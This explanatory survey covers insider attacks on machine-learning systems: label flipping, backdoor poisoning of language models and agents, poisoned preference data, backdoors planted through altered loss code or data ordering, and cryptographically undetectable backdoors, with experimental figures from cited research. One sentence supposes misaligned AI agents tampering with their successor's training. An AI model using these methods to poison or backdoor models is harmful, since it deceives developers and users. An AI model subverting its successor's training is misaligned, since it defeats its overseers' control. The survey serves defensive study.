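# Insider attacks on AI training data, training code and benchmark answer keys

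## Who counts as an insider, and what can they change?

An insider attack on a machine-learning system is deliberate tampering by someone whose job or contract gives them legitimate access to the system's data, code, models or tests. Such attacks combine two older problems. Security staff have long dealt with employees who abuse trust, and researchers have studied the manipulation of learning algorithms since at least 2006. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first such manipulation to that year, in an attack on software that learned to recognise computer worms.

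In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a colleague can read them. Machine-learning systems are open to this kind of abuse because they learn their rules from examples, often millions of them, and store the result as numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the system's behaviour without leaving a suspicious line of code. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, starts from the same premise that control over the data amounts to control over the system's logic.

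*Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's systems or information, including contractors, vendors and repair staff. CISA also counts carelessness and accidents as insider threats, but an attack requires intent. In AI, this definition of an insider covers a great many people, because the machine-learning supply chain (the people, data, code, models and services that go into a finished system) usually runs through several organisations.

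Insiders already have access, so they don't need to break in. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in models, gives this as its main reason for taking insiders as seriously as outside hackers. It adds that junior staff can do real harm, as the alleged sabotage of model training by a ByteDance intern suggests.

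### From raw data to release

Suppose a company wants a model that sorts social-media posts into positive, neutral and negative. It first needs a training set of, say, fifty thousand example posts for the model to learn from. The company's own engineers collect some of these with programs that copy web pages. Others come from vendors who sell ready-made collections, or from academics who publish datasets for free. Any of these people can add, drop or reword posts, and so can whoever cleans the data afterwards. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, notes that an attacker who controls the cleaning scripts can insert bad examples in a form that survives later checks. Cleaning can also remove irregularities that would have revealed the tampering.

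Next, annotators label each post with the answer the model should learn to give, such as "negative" for a complaint about a late train. Some annotators are employees, but more often they work through a contracting firm or a crowd-work website. An annotator can mislabel chosen items and answer honestly on the rest. Crowd-work sites usually combine several people's labels on the assumption that most workers are reliable, and Hershkovitz describes how malicious workers exploit this by picking which items to label. Their false labels can also go unnoticed among other unreliable ones. Ahler and colleagues, whom Hershkovitz cites, found that 25 to 35 per cent of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked suspicious or unreliable, mostly with no sign of malice.

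A small classifier is now ready for training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained in two rounds. The first, pre-training, uses a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The people with access are the engineers who can write to the storage holding that text, those who maintain the filters, and the person in charge of the run, who chooses the data, settings and software versions. All of them may be able to alter the data, and some can alter the training code instead. NIST gives the random number generator and third-party libraries as examples of code that an attacker might modify. If a company pays an outside provider to do the training, the provider's staff can do all of this, and the customer sees only the finished model.

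The second round, fine-tuning, shapes the model's behaviour with much smaller sets of sample answers for it to imitate and ratings in which people mark which of two replies is better. A dishonest writer of sample answers can teach the model a bad habit directly, and a dishonest rater can reward one. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge, without measuring company practice, that developers probably vet this data less strictly than web text, since they expect strangers to poison the web and may underestimate the risk from their own colleagues.

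After training, the company evaluates the model on a test set, which consists of examples kept out of the training set, such as a thousand further posts. To compare its model with other people's, it uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. TweetEval, for example, includes this same task of sorting posts by sentiment. A benchmark scores a model against an answer key, which contains the reference answers, labels or tests. Here, the key is the file that lists post 17 as "negative". In-house evaluation staff can alter the company's own test set. Benchmark authors write the questions and the key. Leaderboard operators, who run public tables of scores, hold the answer key to any hidden test and publish the results.

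Finally, the company releases the model by copying a file of its weights, the numbers set during training, to its servers or a public website. A release engineer or someone at the hosting service could replace that file with another. The NSA warns that damage done at any earlier step spreads after release, because other developers build new models from released ones.

### Hidden behaviour and how to measure it

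A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, whereas some other tampering affects every answer a model gives. For example, the sentiment model might work normally except that it marks every post about artificial intelligence as negative. The trigger is then the mention of AI. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. In a second experiment, their trigger was an unusual way of labelling the options in a multiple-choice question, and the model learned to respond with the content of option A whether or not it was right.

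NIST observes that a backdoor attacker normally needs to control both some of the training data and the finished model's inputs, because the trigger has to appear in both. If the trigger is a nonsense phrase, someone has to get it into those inputs. But ordinary users often write about topics such as AI, so an insider who chose that topic as the trigger could leave the company after training and the backdoor would still activate.

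The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If the model marks 90 out of 100 posts about AI as negative, the rate is 90 per cent. Taken alone the figure can mislead, because some of those posts really are negative and an honest model might lean that way too. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the change from the model as it stood before the tampered training:

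ΔASR = ASR(*M*_FT, *T*) − ASR(*M*_base, *T*)

Here *M*_base is the original model, *M*_FT is the same model after fine-tuning on the attacker's data, and *T* is a set of triggered inputs that the developer never sees. If the original model already marked 30 of the 100 posts as negative, the tampering accounts for 60 percentage points, not 90.

### Three targets and three aims

An insider can change the training data, the training code or the answer key. Stokes, England and Kane distinguish attacks on the first two in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. Data poisoning is deliberately changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Code poisoning, which they call software poisoning, is deliberately changing the software that trains or runs a model while leaving the data alone. They add that an attacker may also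 alter the test set, which includes the answer key.

Banerjee and Aarne also treat the finished weights as a target. They rank direct edits to the weights lower than poisoned data because crude edits are easy to spot. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each one performs, so a sudden drop stands out. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the whole weights file with it.

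An insider's most obvious aim is to make the model worse. Banerjee and Aarne call this sabotage, and it can mean a less capable model or one that wastes computing power. Another aim is to plant hidden behaviour, which they call subversion. Backdoors are the form of subversion that is technically possible today. They also describe "secret loyalties", in which a model would pursue an attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger, but they think current models lack the ability to do this. Their two categories leave out an insider who wants to falsify test results, so that a weak model looks strong or a rival's good one looks poor.

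Poisoned data or code can degrade a model or backdoor it. A false answer key changes only the score, unless a developer trains on the benchmark's own material. Wu and colleagues define an adversarial benchmark as one that someone has built or altered to serve an attacker's purpose. They study attackers who use such benchmarks to get a backdoor into the models of developers who want a higher score. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to detect through performance monitoring and benchmarks, but this holds only if nobody has tampered with the benchmarks.

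### How far each insider can reach

The table sorts the main roles by what each can usually change. Actual permissions vary between organisations, and job titles are a poor guide to them.

| Insider | Training data | Code | Answer key | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Labels on the items they handle | None | Only if they also label test items | Other workers' labels may outvote theirs |
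| Data vendor | Everything in the delivered dataset | None | Only if the vendor also supplies test data | The buyer may filter or reject it |
| Engineer with access to shared storage | Any file they can write to, including colleagues' | Often | If test files sit in the same storage | They must know which files a run will use |
| Person in charge of a training run | Choice and mixture of all data | Training code and settings | Often the in-house tests | Colleagues may be watching the run |
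| Benchmark author | Any training examples issued with the benchmark | Scoring code | All of it | Developers must choose to use the benchmark |
| Leaderboard operator | None | Scoring code | Hidden keys and published scores | The models themselves stay as they were |

The person in charge of a training run has deep control over one model, while a vendor or benchmark author has shallow control over many, since one dataset may go to dozens of customers who have never discussed it with each other. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need, while junior engineers work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention.

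The table includes the vendor and the benchmark author because a company may use their work without checking it. Access controls limit who can write to the company's storage, but when an employee copies an unchecked purchased dataset into it, the vendor's choices enter training just as a colleague's edits would, even if the vendor has no access to the storage. NSA tells organisations not to assume that large third-party datasets are clean, and separately tells them to guard data against insiders from the moment it arrives, but these are the same problem when a supplier's work goes in unchecked.

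*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) classifies attacks by whether the attacker breaks the technical rules of access. Poisoning does not count as a violation, because a person with permission to send data can send bad data, but a provider supplying a backdoored model does. This distinction is hard to apply to a trusted supplier, since the seller of a poisoned dataset and the seller of a poisoned model have both delivered what the customer ordered through the proper channel. The law may be no clearer. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime statute, covers employees who subvert a model through access they were entitled to use.

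An outsider who plants web pages and waits for a developer to collect them is in a weaker position than an insider. The outsider cannot tell whether the developer's programs will pick up the pages, whether the filters will keep them, or whether they will have the intended effect. An insider can read the filter first and write examples to pass it. Banerjee and Aarne call the outsider's method "spray and pray", but they cite a case where it worked. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories, and that text later let users get past the safety limits of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Most fine-tuning data is also private, so an outsider usually cannot tamper with it. A notable exception is that some developers train on users' thumbs-up ratings, which anyone with an account can supply.

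Whether software can be an insider is less settled. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, puts AI agents that operate within a company in the same category as contractors and vendors. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents as a separate kind of attacker that might tamper with the training of its own successor. In either case, what an agent could alter depends on the access a person gave it, as it does for an engineer.

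### Why they do it

Grievance is the most familiar motive, and CISA traces it to events such as a missed promotion, a missing bonus or a dismissal. A competitor can also try to spoil a rival firm's model, perhaps through a contractor or data vendor that both use. Financial gain is a disputed motive. Hershkovitz describes criminals who would poison fraud-detection models so that illicit payments pass, whereas Banerjee and Aarne think ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. Some people act in protest because they object to how a model was made or what it is for. Some artists already protest in a similar way, using a tool called Nightshade to spoil their own images for any company that trains on them without permission. Foreign states can also recruit or place insiders for espionage.

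An insider's motive affects how they tamper. Hershkovitz expects people with a grudge to insert obvious errors, and recruits of a state or a rival to plant subtle faults meant to last. Developers are least ready for the recruits. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading AI companies have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

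## How much training data must be altered to change a model?

The amount depends mainly on what the attacker wants the model to do. Making a model worse at everything requires altering a sizeable share of its training data. Changing how it treats one word, or planting a simple backdoor, can take a few dozen or a few hundred examples.

### Flipping labels

In label flipping, the simplest form of data poisoning, the attacker changes the labels on training examples but not the examples themselves. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. The word "invoice" appears in 40 of the spam emails and 10 of the legitimate ones. A basic filter that counts words and treats spam and legitimate mail as equally likely at the outset would put the chance that an email containing "invoice" is spam at 40 ÷ (40 + 10), or 80 per cent.

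An annotator then relabels 30 of those 40 spam emails as legitimate, changing 0.3 per cent of the labels. The word now appears in 10 emails marked as spam and 40 marked as legitimate, so the filter's estimate falls to 20 per cent and fake invoices start to reach people's inboxes. If the filter used only that word, it would misclassify 30 more emails in every 10,000, a loss of accuracy small enough to be mistaken for chance. A real filter weighs many words, so the attacker would probably have to change the estimates for several of them.

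Spam filters were an early target. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe an attack similar to one that Nelson and colleagues set out in 2008. A dishonest competitor floods a customer with spam that names a rival company until the customer's filter treats the name as a sign of spam. The competitor has to send a great deal of email, whereas an annotator only has to change some labels.

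Flipping labels at random is much less efficient. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three older kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and, separately, on 8,000 images of clothing. They gave 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the images a random wrong label. On the digits, the accuracy of logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, fell from 90 per cent to 88 at the lowest rate and 83 at the highest. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point even with 1,600 wrong labels. An insider who flips labels at random therefore does either very little damage or enough for an ordinary accuracy test to reveal it.

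### Adding a trigger

In backdoor poisoning, the attacker selects some examples, adds the trigger to each one, and replaces the correct output with the output they want. The usual measure of effort is the poison rate:

poison rate = altered examples ÷ all training examples

The spam annotator's poison rate was 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3 per cent.

The best-known early backdoor attack is BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. Their classifier read traffic signs correctly, except that it reported a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. Cinà and colleagues explain that this attack suits a dishonest contractor hired to train a model. The model passes the customer's tests because none of the customer's private test images has a sticker.

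Khan and Abusaqer tried the same method on their digit and clothing images. They put a small white square in the corner of some training images and labelled them all as one chosen class. The attack success rate was between 96.7 and 100 per cent in every test. With 400 poisoned images out of 8,000, no classifier lost more than 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on normal images. Ordinary images have no white square, so the clean data doesn't contradict the link between the square and the chosen class. Neither this experiment nor Wu and colleagues' benchmark attacks show how little poisoned data would have been enough, because the lowest poison rate was 5 per cent in the first and 2 per cent in the second, which went up to 10 per cent.

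Both methods leave wrong labels in the data, which a careful reviewer could notice. Clean-label poisoning avoids this because every poisoned example has a label that looks right. In one version, which Cinà and colleagues credit to Shafahi and colleagues, the attacker takes a photograph of a parrot, correctly labelled "parrot", and adds faint noise. The noise changes the network's internal description of the picture until it nearly matches that of a particular photograph of a dog. After training, the model classifies the dog photograph as a parrot. The attack works only if the developer starts from an existing model and leaves the part that produces these internal descriptions unchanged, because updating that part removes the match.

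Clean-label backdoors are also difficult because the model may not learn the trigger. If a picture of a parrot carries both a sticker and the label "parrot", the model can learn the label from the bird and ignore the sticker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) recount in *Homeopathic Learning* that earlier attackers solved this by making the bird harder to recognise, which left the sticker as the better clue. An insider who can change labels doesn't need to do this, but it would be useful to a malicious data vendor whose customer checks the labels.

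### The 250-document result

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, such as 0.1 per cent, to poison the model. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption.

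Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and trained three models for each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72.

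The researchers tried to make the model produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase, a harmless behaviour that they could measure without further training. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test a model, they gave it the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

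The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The share was about twenty times higher for the smallest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues then tested whether the pattern also held for attacks that did not produce gibberish. They continued training a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters with examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1 and 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They found the same when fine-tuning a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000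 made little difference.

In its summary, Anthropic limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pre-training backdoors would survive fine-tuning. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a speed that varied in ways they could not explain. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

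### Harder behaviour, and what survives fine-tuning

In 2026, two groups tested whether backdoors survive later clean training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then gave every model three rounds of clean training to make it an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program, which is far more dangerous than outputting gibberish.

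The backdoor survived at a poison rate of 0.1 per cent. The most effective version used ordinary file paths containing a company's name as its trigger, and the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 92.7 per cent of test prompts. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so the chance on any single attempt was lower. They defend this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. When the trigger was instead a rare string of symbols inserted into the material the agent read, the attack worked on only 10.5 per cent of prompts.

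The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others resembled forum answers or technical notes and stated as fact that the trigger called for the command. With the file-path trigger, the imitation conversations had a success rate of 3.2 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent for the plain statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean fine-tuning overwrites a learned way of replying more easily than a learned fact.

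However, 0.1 per cent of this training set was roughly half a million documents. When the team cut the poison to 2,500 documents, with the rare string as the trigger, the command appeared on 1.4 per cent of prompts with the trigger and never without it, which suggests that a trace of the backdoor remained. The 1.4 per cent figure comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as many poisoned documents produced the command slightly less often, so the difference between the two is probably noise. The 2,500 documents had very little effect here, though they were ten times as many as reliably produced gibberish in a 13-billion-parameter model. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to more complicated behaviour that has to survive further training.

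Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a milder attack, meant to make models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favour one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, without any trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the largest model's preference for the chosen brand rose by 19 percentage points after pre-training, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model's preference rose by 18.6 points, of which 7.4 remained after fine-tuning.

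The two experiments produced conflicting results on model size. In Graf and colleagues' tests, the larger models lost more of the poison's effect. In Hu and colleagues' tests, success rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest, though all three were trained on the same amount of poisoned data. The trigger may explain the difference, because clean fine-tuning can correct an opinion that affects many ordinary answers but seldom changes behaviour that appears only in a situation missing from the fine-tuning data. Neither group tested this explanation.

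### Does more clean data dilute the poison?

It does when the attacker only wants to make the model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pre-training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

Here Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poison rate, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. In the simplest theory *a* equals 2, so cutting the poison rate to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the model's size and the length of training. The damage still depended on the poison rate, so a saboteur of this kind has to poison more data as the dataset grows to do the same damage.

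The evidence is mixed on whether clean data weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it made almost no difference. *Homeopathic Learning* cites two studies in which it weakened the poison. In one of them, by Rando and Tramèr, a backdoor that worked on every kind of request required poisoning at least about 5 per cent of the preference data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) also reports that clean data can weaken poisoned fine-tuning data if the defender has enough trusted data.

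Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists, which contained no German words. The copy still answered in English. When they added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy responded in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

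Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always contain both the number task and the name, so training cannot separate the two and links German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only remaining clue. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, where *L* is the share of the hidden behaviour that the copy picks up:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c))

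Here *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0, when the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, when they involve exactly the same task. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. This *a* is unrelated to the exponent in the power law above. Clarke and colleagues use 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to about 76 per cent. With only 100 poisoned examples, *L* cannot exceed about 6 per cent, however much clean data the developer adds.

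The experiments fit this pattern. The copy needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to learn the backdoor, and replacing the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the effect. A small image classifier behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 digits with a white patch and the false label "7", then tested the patch on digits they had never poisoned. The classifier identified 9.8 per cent of these as 7s. After the team added 9,000 clean examples of the digits they had poisoned, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

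The language experiments used only small models and fine-tuning data made for the purpose, so dilution may not usually help the attacker. But an insider at a data vendor could deliver a batch that has no effect when the customer tests it alone, then takes effect when the customer mixes in clean data of the same kind.

### Why fine-tuning data gives an insider more leverage

Graf and colleagues estimated that a poisoned comment an outsider aims at a random web page has a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in a training set. They got this figure by multiplying three rates: about 3.4 per cent of pages had comments, 71.9 per cent of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those got through the filters. To get 250 documents into the data, an outsider would have to target somewhere between 100,000 and a million pages, while an engineer who can write to the company's storage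 needs to add only 250 files.

Annotators can rarely alter pre-training text, but they work on much smaller datasets. If a company divides 10,000 sample answers equally among 50 contractors, each writes 200, or 2 per cent of the total. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Fewer may be enough. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes fine-tuning tests with 3 to 50 poisoned examples, in which a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer of them than one with 1.5 billion.

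The annotator also benefits from timing, because fine-tuning comes late and less training follows that might remove the backdoor. The examples also have the same format as the finished model's conversations with users. Hu and colleagues' web-style documents, by contrast, had little visible effect until clean fine-tuning had taught the model to work as an agent.

The other main product of labelling contracts is preference data, the ratings of paired replies. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models on poisoned preference data. They note that developers usually don't know the full history of the comparisons they buy. In one attack, they altered 3 per cent of the comparisons so that the preferred reply mentioned a target, such as Tesla or Donald Trump, whenever the user's message ended with the trigger phrase "What do you think?" In another, they added the trigger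 to 5 per cent of the comparisons and swapped the better and worse replies, so that the model would become less helpful or less truthful when the trigger appeared.

Results varied widely between models. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the share of replies that mentioned the target by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Bigger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. The choice of trigger could matter as much as the choice of model. On Llama-3-8b, an open model from Meta, the trigger "What do you think?" raised mentions of Tesla by 5.6 points, while the out-of-place word "SUDO" raised them by 96.6.

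Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01 to 5 per cent. Each equal increase in the rate multiplied the number of mentions of the target by roughly the same factor. Because they kept the size of the dataset fixed, the number of poisoned examples rose with the rate, and their results cannot show which of the two mattered. The results therefore do not contradict Souly and colleagues, who found that the number matters and the rate does not.

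How much data an annotator must poison depends on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the comparisons, while older methods based on an algorithm called PPO first train a separate model to score replies. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data, whereas PPO-based methods needed at least 4 per cent. In a set of 40,000 comparisons, that is 200 poisoned comparisons for DPO and at least 1,600 for PPO. An annotator who handles 100 a day would need two working days for DPO and at least 16 for PPO.

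These experiments generally give the attacker more freedom than many annotators have. Fu and colleagues added the trigger to the user's message and, in the Tesla attack, rewrote the reply. A worker who only picks the better of two finished replies can do neither, and would have to choose a trigger that already occurs in the messages, such as a topic. Workers who write the messages or sample answers are not limited in this way. Souly and colleagues name infiltrated contractors as a possible route into fine-tuning data, but add that its practicality is less well studied than that of web poisoning.

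## What can someone who controls the training code do without touching the data?

Someone who controls the training code can plant a backdoor, ruin a model or slow its training without changing any of the training files the company approved. Anyone who later audits the data will find nothing wrong, because the tampering happens in the software that determines what the model learns from each example.

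### One training step

Training repeats a short routine, often hundreds of thousands of times. First, the code draws a batch of examples, such as 32 of the fifty thousand posts in the sentiment model's training set. The model predicts a label for each post, and a loss function turns its mistakes into a single number. A common loss for one post is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 if *p* is 0.1. Next, the code computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Finally, the code moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

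θ_new = θ_old − η *g*

Here θ stands for the weights, *g* for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.500 whose gradient is 2 becomes 0.480.

An insider can hide a change at any of these points. The code that draws batches can skip every post about one company, or repeat some posts far more often than others, so the model learns from a different dataset than the one on disk. An altered loss can reward the wrong answer whenever a post contains a trigger. Reversing the sign of the update moves the weight in the example above to 0.520 and makes the model worse at every step, which engineers would soon notice. Shrinking the update to a tenth of its size moves the weight only to 0.498, and is harder to spot because the run looks like one with a badly chosen learning rate.

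Engineers monitor a training run through charts of its loss and accuracy, and the training code usually supplies those figures. An insider can change the code to report false figures, so that a failing run looks healthy while the company pays for weeks of wasted computing. The false figures don't change the model itself, so anyone who tests a saved copy with separate software can expose the fraud.

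### Backdoors planted through the loss

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the loss calculation. The paper calls the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. Someone who contributes to an open-source training library is in this position. An engineer inside the company can often see all three, which makes the attack easier.

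Whenever a batch reaches the loss calculation, the attacker's code makes altered copies of some examples in memory. It might insert a chosen name into film reviews and label the copies "positive". It then computes one loss on the real reviews and another on the altered ones, and returns a mixture:

*L* = α *L*_main + (1 − α) *L*_backdoor

The rest of the training code runs as normal, and the altered reviews are never written to disk. The weight α, which is between 0 and 1, is hard to choose. If it is too high, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too low, the model gets worse at its main task. A blind attacker can't experiment to find a good value, so the code keeps either task from dominating the other by recalculating α during training, picking the value that makes the combined gradient as small as possible.

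The table gives some of the results. In each pair of figures, the first is for an honest model and the second for the backdoored one.

| Normal task | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Accuracy on normal task | Success of hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects in photographs | One altered pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | A pattern of pixels | Multiply the two digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
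| Count the faces in a photograph | One altered pixel | Identify four chosen people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judge film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

The model trained without the attack already classified about half of the reviews naming Ed Wood as positive, so the attack raised that share by 45 percentage points, to 98%. The face-counting attack has the lowest success rate but is perhaps the most troubling, because a customer who bought the model to count visitors would also have a model that can recognise particular people.

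The extra calculations take time and memory. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reduced this overhead considerably by attacking only near the end of training, or only one batch in ten. A user would need to know how long a run without the attack takes on the same hardware and settings to notice the overhead that remained.

A careful reader of the code could find the attack, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge, but automated tests probably would not. In three popular libraries, the tests checked that the loss had the right number of entries, but not that its value was correct. Exact values are hard to test because they vary with hardware and chance. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the same libraries still relied on basic tests four years later.

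Some later work uses code poisoning to steal training data. In federated learning, people train a shared model on their own devices and send back only the updates, so that their data stays private. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches* shows that a malicious server can alter the training code and reconstruct the data anyway. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) puts the attack in the code that comes with a downloaded model. While a company fine-tunes the model on its own machines, the code searches the private data for secrets, such as random strings of characters, and trains the model to reveal them in response to a trigger.

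### Attacks through the order of the data

An insider can also leave the loss unchanged and alter only the order of the training examples. Suppose the sentiment model trains on all the positive posts and then on all the negative ones. By the end it will lean towards answering "negative", even though it trained on every post once and every label was right.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, explain the effect by expanding the result of *N* training steps:

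θ_end ≈ θ_start − η Σ_*j* *g*_*j* + η² Σ_*j* Σ_{*k*<*j*} *H*_*j* *g*_*k*

Here *g*_*j* is the gradient for batch *j* at the starting weights, and *H*_*j* describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any batch order, but the second depends on which batches came earlier. Normal training relies on random order to keep the second sum from consistently pushing the model in a bad direction.

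In this attack, the attacker cannot see the model being trained. The attack code sits between the stored data and the training run, perhaps in the storage software or the program that draws batches. It trains a small stand-in model on the same examples, ranks them by the stand-in's loss, and delivers them to the training run in a harmful order, such as lowest loss first.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a model trained without the attack reached 90.5 per cent accuracy. Changing only the order of whole batches lowered this to between 78 and 80 per cent, and regrouping the individual photographs into different batches lowered it to the level of guessing. On a set of news articles, reordering whole batches did almost no harm. In one test, using a bad order for only the tenth of 100 passes through the data left the final model 3 points less accurate.

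An attacker can also plant a backdoor by choosing the order of the training data. The attacker works out the gradient that a batch of photographs with a trigger and false labels would produce, then searches the genuine photographs for a batch with nearly the same gradient. Training on such batches teaches the model to respond to the trigger, even though none of the photographs contain it. With access to the model, the attack succeeded on 91 per cent of triggered images, compared with over 99 per cent for ordinary poisoning and about 10 per cent by chance. With only the stand-in model, the best result was 68 per cent.

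The attack is somewhat weaker than these figures suggest. Success varied widely between target classes, and the trigger altered 30 per cent of the image. A different trigger of the same size worked on only 34 per cent of images when the attacker had access to the model, and 18 per cent without it. The target was also a small image classifier, so the experiment doesn't show that ordering could plant a backdoor in a large language model. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their training came from.

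### Backdoors beyond detection

Researchers had long alternated between developing new backdoor attacks and new ways to detect them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can find certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. An employee who trains models for the bank could do the same.

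To define "undetectable", let *D* be any test that runs in a feasible time and outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The advantage of the test is

|Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(honest model) = 1]|

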